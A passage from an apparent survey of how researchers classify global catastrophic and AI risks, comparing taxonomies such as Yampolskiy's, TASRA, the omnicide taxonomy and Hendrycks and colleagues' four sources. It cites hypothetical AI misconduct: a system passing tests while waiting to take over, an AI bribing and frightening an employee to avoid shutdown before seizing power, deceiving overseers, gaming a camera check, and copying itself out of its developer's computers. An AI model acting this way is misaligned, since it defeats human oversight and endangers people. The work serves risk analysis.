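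Some outcomes would fit the sequence if it had a new final phase. For a nuclear war, an analyst could keep c and g and then estimate the chance of permanent collapse separately from the chance of extinction. Other outcomes do not follow the sequence at all. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a different one for permanent human disempowerment, in which people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way to get it back. This gradual disempowerment may involve no catastrophe to prevent, no global emergency to respond to and no survivors to protect. Sienicki and Sienicki look instead at whether people keep the right to make decisions, the ability to replace the AI systems, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement.

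## Sorting by vulnerability and interaction

Some researchers classify the weaknesses and connections in a society that could turn an ordinary shock into a catastrophe, rather than tracing the effects of one event as stage-based schemes do. They think lists of hazards miss much of the danger, partly because small shocks are far more common than large ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an asteroid big enough to end civilisation hits the Earth once every 100,000 years, and that severe but ordinary shocks, such as financial crashes or failed harvests, come once a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a permanent global collapse. Over a century, the asteroid adds a risk of 0.1 per cent and the ordinary shocks add about 1 per cent, but a list of civilisation-ending hazards would include only the asteroid.

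Liu and colleagues call such collapses "boring apocalypses". They borrow the historian Niall Ferguson's picture of a civilisation as a sandcastle that one more grain can bring down. Past collapses stayed regional because civilisations were largely separate, but the same causes could now spread through a connected world. They do not apply this argument to every hazard. Stronger institutions would not help, for example, if a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable.

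### Classes of vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2018, divide vulnerability into four classes by how it comes about, and divide exposure in parallel:

| Class | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological (part of being human on Earth) | People need food, water and air almost continuously | People live on a planet with supervolcanoes |
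| Passive vulnerability, indirect exposure | Governments have not invested in food sources for a volcanic winter | Fishing fleets take more than fish stocks can replace |
| Active vulnerability, direct exposure | Centralised, uniform electricity grids could fail in a solar flare | Enthusiasts send messages into space that hostile aliens might receive |
| Intentional | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false | States keep biological weapons as a deterrent |

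The last three classes of vulnerability match the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. Liu and colleagues, who approach the subject through law and policy, think that the further down the table a weakness is, the more governments can do about it. A government can redesign a power grid, for example, but it can't remove the human need for air.

They also divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. Security flaws in computer chips used worldwide are an active built vulnerability, which engineers might fix. Engineers could do little about the lack of global coordination on existential risks, which is a passive institutional vulnerability, or the habit of dismissing disaster scenarios as science fiction, which is a passive cultural one.

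Intentional weaknesses are the hardest to remove, because somebody wants them. A nuclear force that could never launch by accident would be slower to retaliate and might deter less. People also accept danger in where they live. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding the city, knowing it would remain unsafe. Residents had good cultural and historical reasons to return.

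The exposure classes are less clear than the vulnerability classes. An exposure is direct or indirect depending on how complicated the chain of causes is, but Liu and colleagues class deforestation as direct and overfishing as indirect for no obvious reason.

Their main practical conclusion is that people can adapt to existential risks as well as try to prevent them. Preparing to withstand an apocalypse makes sense if much of the damage would come from weak institutions, though it sounds absurd if the apocalypse is a single overwhelming blow. They also warn that removing one hazard can create a false sense of safety. AI surveillance might stop a terrorist from engineering a pandemic, for example, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal the hidden missiles on which nuclear deterrence depends.

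### Risks that arise inside the global system

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that most hazards and vulnerabilities have a common source. They call it the global system, meaning the worldwide network of economic, political and cultural relations, together with the materials it uses. An engineer can understand a jet engine by studying its parts. The global system is different because much of its behaviour comes from interactions that nobody planned. Their framework has four elements:

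- **Hazards** are the events or processes that could directly lead to a catastrophe. Asteroids come from outside the system, but climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI come from inside it.
- **Amplification** is the process that makes a catastrophe much larger than the hazard's direct impact. In March 2021 one container ship blocked the Suez Canal, and the lost trade cost billions of dollars.
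- **Vulnerability** is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces.
- **Latent risk** stays dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, they would create a risk of very rapid warming if the spraying ever stopped.

Arnscheidt and colleagues explain how hazard, vulnerability and amplification fit together by imagining a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a harder push sends it over the ridge and down the other side. The push is the hazard, a shallow valley is one kind of vulnerability, and the long roll downhill is amplification. Amplification can also result from many smaller pushes, such as the economic and political disruptions that advanced AI could cause. Some researchers call this accumulative risk.

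Hazards arise inside the system because companies and governments often gain from creating them. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But these producers and states are also under competitive pressure, which rewards whatever helps one company or country, even if it endangers everyone.

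Vulnerability grows for similar reasons. Arnscheidt and colleagues identify three trends behind it:

1. **The world is more connected.** The number of air passengers doubled from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019, which gave diseases more ways to travel.
2. **It is less diverse.** Farmers increasingly depend on a few species of grain, and a few companies and countries dominate food production.
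3. **People depend more on advanced technology**, and may lose the simpler methods that it replaced.

These trends also make small shocks easier to handle, since a country with a poor harvest can buy food abroad. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare the effect to tying together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. This trade-off makes their claim hard to test, because success in handling small shocks is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a very large one.

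They suggest treating global catastrophic risk as a single risk to which many things contribute, instead of a set of separate risks. That fits their evidence, but it makes it harder to give each threat its own UN body, as Boyd and Wilson proposed. They also admit that talk of "the system" can hide the responsibility of particular people. The figures on fossil fuel producers and nuclear states help correct this by showing where regulation or diplomacy could start.

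### Ord's risk factors

Ord keeps the list of separate risks and adds risk factors to it. One can measure a factor by how much existential risk would disappear without it:

contribution = P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe if the factor were at its minimum)

His main example is war between great powers. In *The Precipice* he guessed that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would stay at peace. He puts the total risk at one in six, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, more than 150 times the risk he gives for supervolcanoes. A list of ways to go extinct could easily omit such a war, even though it adds far more risk by these estimates than some of the usual entries.

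*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) distinguishes three ways in which such conflict could lead to catastrophe. International tension could weaken cooperation or encourage dangerous competition even without a war. A war could cause a catastrophe directly or in combination with another risk. Diplomats could reduce the tension well before a war, but once one had begun, only peace talks or better weapons controls would help.

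Risk factors can also change quickly. Ord later wrote that nuclear war had seemed "a forgotten menace" when he was writing the book, and that the chance of one had since increased. He also distinguishes between reducing a risk and discovering that it was always smaller than estimated. Cuts in emissions have reduced the risk from climate change, whereas evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than people feared has only corrected the estimate.

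Ord also describes security factors, which lower existential risk. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a response to the chapter on how risks compare and combine, accepts both ideas but finds no clear way to use them when setting priorities. It gives the example of one person who wants to work on AI because it has the highest probability of causing an existential catastrophe, and another who prefers to work on nuclear war because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more exposed to other risks. Ord offers several such considerations without a rule for weighing them, so each person can choose the ones that support a conclusion they have already reached.

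The subtraction above partly addresses this criticism, because it measures hazards and risk factors in the same unit. But the results can't be added. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would require both a great-power war and an engineered virus. Preventing either one would remove the whole 2 per cent, so each contributes 2 per cent, and adding them would give 4 per cent, double the actual risk. The figures are still useful for choosing what to work on, as long as nobody treats them as shares of a total.

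### Features of hazards that can escalate

Stauffer and colleagues picked the ten hazards in the UN catalogue on which experts most agreed, then looked for features the hazards shared, so that governments could prepare for new ones. All 26 people who rated international armed conflict said it could escalate into a global catastrophe, while respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods. Agreement does not measure the size of the danger, which may help explain why harmful algal blooms are among the ten. Respondents also named climate change and AI as important drivers missing from the catalogue.

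Stauffer and colleagues then identified ten shared features. They matched each one with a weakness in government and a smaller disaster that illustrates it:

| Feature of the hazard | Disaster that illustrates the weakness |
|---|---|
| It grows exponentially and spreads by itself | West African Ebola outbreak, 2014–2016 |
| Its reach is global | Covid-19 pandemic |
| Its effects cascade between sectors and regions | Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 |
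| It changes economies and societies irreversibly | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
| It overwhelms the usual response | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| It erodes trust and cooperation | Cold War |
| It is uncertain and complex | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Governments share responsibility for it | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| It comes from technology | Research on more transmissible bird flu, 2011 |
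| It is new and results from development | Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 |

The features work better as a list of things to prepare for than as a test of which hazards will escalate. None of the disasters in the table became a global catastrophe by the report's definition, which requires the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population or a change in humanity's future course. Some hazards on the list also lack some of the features (volcanic gases, for example, do not come from technology), and Stauffer and colleagues set no minimum number that a hazard must have. But a health ministry can still plan for overwhelmed hospitals without knowing which disease will cause the surge in patients.

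### Climate change as a set of links

Climate change is a good case for this approach because its direct effects seem unlikely to kill everyone. Beard and co-authors (2021) report that heat could become a serious threat to survival in some regions after about 7 °C of warming, and for most of the world's population after about 11 °C. Even with very high emissions, 7 °C is very unlikely by 2100. They therefore applied Avin's three dimensions, together with the classes of Liu and colleagues, to look for indirect routes to catastrophe. One route is a loop through three systems:

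1. Warming damages ecosystems, which reduces pollination and soil fertility and spreads pests.
2. The damage, together with extreme weather, disrupts the supply of food.
3. Food shortages contribute to conflict and the failure of states.
4. Weakened governments stop protecting the environment, so ecosystems deteriorate further.

Beard and co-authors call such a loop a "global systems death spiral". Failures in the loop could spread through all of Avin's groups of mechanisms. The atmosphere is global, trade networks can carry shortages between countries, and pests and ideas copy themselves.

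The evidence for a link from food to politics is mixed. A survey of studies found that extreme weather affected violence more than long-term climate trends did, and that small-scale violence was affected more than international war. Beard and co-authors also cite a model that identified 14 routes to nuclear war, along with 60 historical incidents that might have started one. They infer that nuclear peace has depended on leaders' ability to defuse crises and that climate change might weaken this ability, but they knew of no rigorous assessment of that effect.

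A critic of the paper disputed the link from climate to food. Studies typically estimate crop losses of up to about 20 per cent for 5 °C of warming, whereas better farming is projected to raise yields by 25 to 150 per cent by 2050. Beard and co-authors replied that their concern was sudden disruption. High average yields would help little if several major harvests failed in the same year, but the death spiral then depends on how likely such a year is, and average yields don't measure that.

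### Chains that might stop

Even a loop that reinforces itself need not run out of control. Suppose that each trip round it adds a fraction k of the damage done on the previous trip. If k is less than 1, then

total damage = initial damage ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.5, the loop doubles the initial damage, and with k at 0.9, it multiplies it by ten. k must be at least 1 for the damage to keep growing until something else stops it. Beard and co-authors describe the loop without estimating k, so they show how a spiral could happen without showing that one would.

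The historical record is of little help with such estimates. If the modern global economy has faced one severe shock a decade since 1950, it has survived about eight without a permanent collapse. Even if each shock had carried a one-in-four risk of such a collapse, the economy would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving all eight (0.75⁸). The record is therefore compatible with the 1 chance in 1,000 in the opening example, with a chance hundreds of times larger, and with one close to zero.

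Extinction requires further steps. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe how scattered groups of survivors might become too small to cooperate and then die out, but they call extinction "a high bar" and consider any reasoning about life after a collapse speculative. The approach supports claims about global catastrophe more strongly than claims about extinction.

It can also include too much. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after disasters, says in *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* that most catastrophic risks could set off others. Liu and colleagues count urbanisation, inequality and scientific curiosity among the contributors to exposure. If almost every social problem fits somewhere in the scheme, knowing that a particular problem fits does little to help an official decide how to spend a limited budget. Liu and colleagues concede that the added complexity makes responses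 harder to frame, and leave open whether it is worthwhile.

But some connections matter more than others. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend looking for leverage points, where a small intervention would have a large effect. One example is access to the computing power that AI developers need. Ord's subtraction could also help, since it would show that a factor with many weak connections contributes little. Both methods need estimates of how large the effects are, as well as a diagram of what affects what.

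### Protection against many hazards at once

The best reason to study vulnerability despite these problems is that one improvement may help against many hazards. Suppose five separate hazards each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. A programme that halved the risk from one of them would reduce the total risk by about half a percentage point. A programme that made society slightly more resilient and cut all five risks by a tenth would achieve about the same reduction. It might also help against hazards that nobody had listed.

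*A Critique of The Precipice* recommends resilience for this reason. It compares existential risks with the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on calculations that missed rare disasters. It proposes protecting the systems people need for survival and recovery, including food, water, medicine, energy and stored knowledge. Once this protection reaches an acceptable level, which the paper does not specify, the remaining effort could go to particular hazards. The paper also acknowledges that a plan to preserve the core of humanity treats the deaths of many other people as acceptable losses.

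ALLFED gives an example of two hazards that called for the same protection. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia were already suffering one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. Lockdowns kept workers from travelling while locusts ate crops, and together they strained food supplies far more than either might have alone. Food reserves would have helped with both hazards, but a vaccine would have helped only with the pandemic.

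Spare capacity costs money in ordinary years, so a company that maintains it may lose business to one that does not. Arnscheidt and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for backups, to divide critical systems into parts that can fail separately, and to preserve a variety of responses. Variety matters because identical backups can fail together. A country that buys wheat from three suppliers is safer if one goes bankrupt, but a disease that kills wheat could ruin all three harvests.

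## AI schemes that sort by cause and responsibility

The general schemes based on cause give AI a single entry, although it could be a terrorist's weapon, a faulty product, a competitor for jobs and resources, or a social force that changes how companies and governments behave. A disease that kills wheat, by contrast, threatens people only by reducing the food supply. A single entry for AI doesn't help someone choose between guarding an AI system against thieves, testing it for faults and persuading rival companies to slow down.

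Some researchers therefore think AI needs its own classification, and several of them sort possible disasters by who or what would cause them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) justifies this on the practical grounds that measures against people with bad intentions differ greatly from those against AI systems with bad intentions. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise observe that misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competition may have different causes and need different safeguards.

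### When and how a system became dangerous

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, presented what he believed was the first systematic classification of this kind. He divided the pathways by timing, before or after deployment, and by four causes. People might make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, something in its environment might do so, or the system might change itself ("independently"). That gives eight cells, for which he offered these examples among others:

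| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the software | A hacker reverses one sign in the system's goal, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Astronomers receive a complete AI program in a signal from space, and it turns out to be hostile | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
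| Independently | A simple AI improves itself and develops its own goals | A self-improving AI passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy worried most about the top row, systems that are dangerous by design, because their designers can build in all the other faults too. He also pointed out that sceptics can't dismiss the danger from these systems as a side effect that may never appear, as they often do with AI dangers. His argument shows how much harm a malicious designer could do, but not how many such designers there are. His main examples were military robots and cyberweapons, whose makers want to defeat an enemy, not destroy humanity.

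He admitted that the boundaries are loose. A fault can enter at both stages, and "before deployment" means little for a system that keeps rewriting itself. Most problems fit several cells, so he listed each under the most likely one. Oddly, his design mistakes include a hypothetical AI that the Islamic State builds correctly to enforce its own law. He put it there because people in the West would consider it malevolent.

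Yampolskiy's scheme predates today's AI systems, but other researchers have kept using it. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) applied it to machine learning and added examples of hacked systems, and *The AI risk repository* (2024) adapted it for a much larger collection of risks. *Astra* (2026) has a similar table with three stages (development, deployment and usage), and it records the responsible party separately from the intent. If someone makes a deepfake, for example, the responsible party is the user and the harm is intentional. This improves on Yampolskiy's columns, which combine the two. But when the fault lies in the design, *Astra* lists the AI system itself as the responsible party, so a regulator learns nothing about the people who designed it.

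### Five questions about the creators

In May 2010, stock-trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though the damage was later reversed. This "flash crash" is hard to place in Yampolskiy's table, since each program may have done what its own designers wanted. Critch and Russell (2023) objected in *TASRA* that the table is incomplete because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention, and there may be no such intention when several systems with different purposes interact.

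Their alternative is a decision tree. Safety engineers use similar trees to check that they have thought of every way a machine could fail. It applies to any case in which AI technology leads to harm on the scale of a whole society, and it has five questions:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is Type 1, **diffusion of responsibility**.
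2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, **bigger than expected**.
3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, **worse than expected**.
4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, **willful indifference**.
5. Are they primarily state actors? If not, it is Type 5, **criminal weaponization**. If they are, it is Type 6, **state weaponization**.

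Critch and Russell illustrate the first four types with stories. In the main story about diffused responsibility, companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they can mine, build and ship goods without people. Their goals are a blend of profit, size and market share that the software learned by imitating business leaders. By the time people are sure that these goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. Some other AI schemes start from the distinction between accumulative catastrophes, like this one, and decisive ones.

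In one example of an impact that is bigger than expected, developers test a chatbot that advises people on stress. Users are happy with it in a six-month trial, so the developers release a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties come to use it. The chatbot often suggests getting some distance from the source of the stress. When whole groups of friends receive this advice together, they leave their jobs and colleges together. The developers missed this danger because they had not recruited groups of friends for the trial.

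In the story about a worse-than-expected impact, a large company expects its email assistant to be widely used and helpful. The assistant learns that people accept its drafts more often when it makes them nervous about the recipient, and over several years much of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. In the story about willful indifference, a company finds a similar pattern in its own product. Some employees complain, but the pattern is profitable, and an outside audit fails because nobody can interpret the software.

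The types are useful because they point to different remedies. A better trial might have caught the chatbot's effect on friends, but it would do nothing about a company that already knows its product is harmful. Critch and Russell suggest addressing impacts that are bigger than expected with systems that account for how many copies of themselves are running. A million copies of a bot could cause a dangerous crowd by each sending someone to Central Park for lunch, even though one copy doing so is harmless. They recommend audits and software that auditors can understand as remedies for indifference. They also want an institution that monitors how algorithms interact across the whole economy, to address diffused responsibility.

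The tree has no category for AI as an actor with its own aims. A superintelligence that killed everyone would count as "worse than expected", like the email assistant, if its developers had believed it was safe, and as "willful indifference" if they had thought the risk was substantial and gone ahead. The second label could apply to quite a few real developers, since AI executives were among those who signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But "indifference" seems the wrong word for a company that takes the danger seriously and spends heavily on reducing it, whatever one thinks of its decision to continue.

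### Who intends the killing

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do give AI its own class. Their subject is omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans, and they wrote for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask how. They first divide cases by whether an intent to kill lies behind the event, and then by who holds it. Each class has a story:

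- **Unintentional**: Robots win legal rights, then outnumber people as workers and voters. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than crops, and most people starve.
- **States**: Governments program fleets of drones to attack whenever a rival crosses a certain line. Each attack crosses another line, and the resulting war kills almost everyone.
- **Institutions**: Robotics companies fight their own governments. One of them releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails.
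- **Individuals**: Terrorists rehearse the destruction of humanity in simulated worlds, with AI assistants, until they have removed every flaw from the plan. Then they carry it out.
- **AI**: A social media system that wants to avoid being shut off bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a more capable AI. The two systems seize power, build an economy that needs no people, and use the survivors as raw material.

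When a case fits more than one class, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the earliest one on the list. They also borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills many is guilty of murdering them all. The drone war therefore counts as intentional, even though no government in the story wants humanity to die.

Transferred intent is difficult to apply to Critch and Tsimerman's own example of an unintentional omnicide. Some people in that story protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman could reasonably reply that most of the victims starve, and that the intent to kill protesters does not cause the starvation, but someone else classifying the story might decide differently.

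Two of TASRA's six types cover intended harm, whereas four of the omnicide taxonomy's five classes cover intended killing. TASRA is therefore better for comparing kinds of carelessness, and the omnicide taxonomy for comparing kinds of attacker. The omnicide taxonomy is also much narrower. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and a permanent tyranny would not count as omnicide because its subjects stay alive.

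### Overlapping sources of risk

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguish four sources of risk instead of looking for one responsible party:

- **Malicious use**: People use AI on purpose to cause widespread harm. In 2022 researchers altered a drug-design system so that it sought toxic molecules, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.
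- **AI race**: Competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, although this is in nobody's interest.
- **Organizational risks**: Companies with a poor safety culture have accidents, ignore internal warnings, or let their systems leak or be stolen.
- **Rogue AIs**: A system pursues a flawed goal, acquires new goals, seeks power or deceives its overseers. One robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have succeeded.

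Hendrycks and colleagues describe the causes behind these sources as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, citing Yampolskiy. They dropped his division by timing and changed the meaning of "environment". His environmental examples were cosmic rays and signals from space, while theirs are rival companies and hostile armies. The new meaning is much more useful, because governments can regulate competition. The four sources remain in use alongside TASRA. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) discusses both among the schemes for identifying AI risks.

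*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) sorts catastrophes by the part that AI plays in them. In the first branch, misaligned AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity. In the second, AI worsens other sources of existential risk, either by making a lasting dystopia possible or by helping people develop something deadly, such as a new pathogen. In the third, AI worsens risk factors, for instance by making war more likely or making it harder for people to find out what is true. In the fourth, conflict between powerful AI systems leads to astronomical suffering. For example, one system might threaten to create suffering digital people to get what it wants from another.

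Clarke called this classification a "quick attempt" and did not find it fully satisfying. A reader replying to *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* proposed moving dangerous technologies to the branch for risk factors. Clarke answered that a pathogen that kills everyone is itself a source of existential risk, but agreed that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, a nuclear war belongs in the second branch if civilisation never recovers, and in the third if it only leaves countries less able to cooperate.

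Clarke's branches also do little to separate risks by responsibility. A pathogen that a terrorist designed with AI and one that escaped from a well-meaning laboratory would go in the same branch. This is a weakness for a court, but less of one for a funder deciding whether to support research on AI itself or on the dangers that AI makes worse. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, summarises Clarke's scheme alongside TASRA and the four sources of risk described by Hendrycks and colleagues. Arda also lists twelve political risks, without trying to keep them separate.

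### Accidents, misuse and structure

Before most of these schemes appeared, analysts commonly sorted AI risks into just two groups: accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the careless engineer or the criminal. They wanted analysts to look also at structure, meaning the surroundings in which people act and the incentives they face.

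Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent interpretation helped to start and widen the war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, a technology contributed to a catastrophe even though it worked as intended and nobody misused it.

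Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe two directions of influence. AI can change the structure, for example by helping one country locate another's missiles and submarines. The second country might then strike first in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to retaliate, perhaps using weapons that contain no AI. Structure can also change how people build AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but engineers had switched emergency braking off. They feared that overcautious braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

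To tell whether structure matters, one can ask how much the risk would fall if a single person or company behaved better. Imagine ten companies, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous system:

chance that at least one does = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

If one of the ten companies became perfectly careful, the chance would still be 87 per cent (1 − 0.8⁹). A rule that halved the danger from each company would lower it to 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set off the slide.

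They offered structure as an additional perspective, not a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the EA Forum, develops the point. The Uber crash was partly an accident but also had structural causes. Because the categories overlap, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how important incentives are to a particular risk. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, nevertheless treats structural risks as a subject in their own right.

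In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) called the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, like climate change. He objected that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He thought most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

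Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes defended the underlying distinction, because newcomers often assume that AI could kill everyone only if somebody wanted it to.

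A comment on the *Clarifications* post suggests a legal scale that would settle much of this dispute. The scale has five levels: intent, oblique intent (the person knows the harm will be a side effect), recklessness (the person knows it might be), negligence (the person should have known it might be), and true accident. On this scale, Krueger's selfish developers are reckless. The Uber engineers were at least negligent, even if they were under pressure.

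*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its strategy concentrates on the first two because ordinary safety practices such as testing should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and structural risks often need a separate solution for each case. A risk can also belong to more than one class. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

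### A race, a release and a crime

Mixed cases don't require a scheming AI. Suppose that several companies are racing to release a powerful system, and that one of them skips its security tests to get there first. A criminal then uses the system to design a virus that kills almost everyone. The schemes would classify the case as follows:

| Scheme | Where the case goes | What the label omits |
|---|---|---|
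| Yampolskiy | On purpose, after deployment | The race and the skipped tests |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | The race and the criminal |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intentional, by individuals | The race and the company |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, organizational risks and malicious use | Nothing important, but the case has three labels |
| Clarke | AI worsens another source of existential risk | Who did what |
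| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, with structural causes | How much the company is to blame |

Hendrycks and colleagues handle the case best and describe a very similar one. In their version, a race leads a company to spend less on security, its system leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. They can describe the whole chain because they don't require each case to have a single source. But anyone adding up the probabilities for each source would count this case three times.

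The omnicide taxonomy clearly classifies this case only if the criminal wanted to kill. If he released the virus to murder a few people and it spread further than he expected, transferred intent still makes the omnicide intentional. If he only wanted to make people mildly ill and demand a ransom, the omnicide would be unintentional, in the same class as the starvation caused by the robot economy. The company's conduct and the victims' fate would be the same in all these versions.

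TASRA is harder to apply, because all its questions are about the creators. The company created the system and expected it to have a major impact. If the company did not foresee a substantial risk, the case is "worse than expected", and if it did, the case is "willful indifference". The criminal created the virus but not the AI, so the decision tree never reaches the question about criminals. Yet Critch and Russell's own examples of criminal weaponization, a delivery drone adapted to carry explosives and a therapy program altered to cause trauma, both involve systems that were not created as weapons.

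They could reply that anyone who alters a system has created a new one. That works for the therapy program, but a criminal who only types requests into a chatbot hasn't altered it. One could also argue that the criminal's case belongs under diffusion of responsibility, since that type's explanation mentions accountability for a technology's "creation or use", and here the creator and the user are different people.

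Critch and Russell's taxonomy is still exhaustive in the sense they intended. Every question has a "no" branch, so every case that enters the tree ends up in some category. Even Yampolskiy's cosmic ray case counts as "worse than expected" if the company had thought its system important and safe. But this completeness depends partly on Type 1, which they describe as a hedge in case the other types missed something. Type 1 therefore serves some of the same purpose as Bostrom's entries for unforeseen risks, although it is more clearly defined and comes with its own remedies.

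The tree is exhaustive only for harms that AI led to. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear war example, AI frightens a government into attacking but plays no part in the fighting, so people could disagree about whether the tree covers it. The questions also assume that a system's creators agree with one another. If a company's engineers expect a disaster and its executives don't, the case could be classed as either "willful indifference" or "worse than expected". Treating the company as disunited would put the case under "diffusion of responsibility", even though everyone knows which company built the system.

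A better approach would be to judge intent separately for each party. On the legal scale, the criminal acted with intent and the company was reckless or negligent. The pressure of the race would need its own entry because no single party created it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, took a step in this direction by comparing how responsible different kinds of actor are for each of 24 risks. Separate judgements are harder to summarise than a single label, but a regulator could use them to hold the company to account without excusing the criminal.

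## AI schemes that sort by speed and final state

Asking who is responsible is of limited use for AI catastrophes that have no obvious culprit, such as the one in Critch and Russell's story about automated companies. Other researchers classify AI catastrophes by how people lose control, how quickly they lose it, and what is left afterwards.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, and passive when people hand over important decisions to them because of competition or trust. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* focuses on power-seeking systems because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

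*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes another classification, by Bales, in which AI systems might dominate people, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by taking the main role in deciding humanity's future. Passive loss of control could disenfranchise everyone even if no system dominated anyone.

### Levels of AI power

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sorting catastrophes by the power of the AI. They argued that different catastrophes dominate at each level of AI development, so safety measures have to change as AI advances. Their scheme crosses three levels (narrow, young and mature AI) with five kinds of agency: human, AI, the relationship between an AI and humans, many agents, and none. A terrorist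 who uses a drug-design program to find a poison would belong under narrow AI and human agency.

A single scale of power is less convincing now, because AI systems have become much better at some things than at others. Sienicki and Sienicki separate five properties that such a scale combines: capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and strategic competence. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but can only answer questions may have little influence, while a much weaker one that runs part of a power grid could cause a disaster.

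### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes catastrophes by their causal path. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring factories and power stations, which give it still more computing power. This process has no natural check like the shortage of prey that limits predators.

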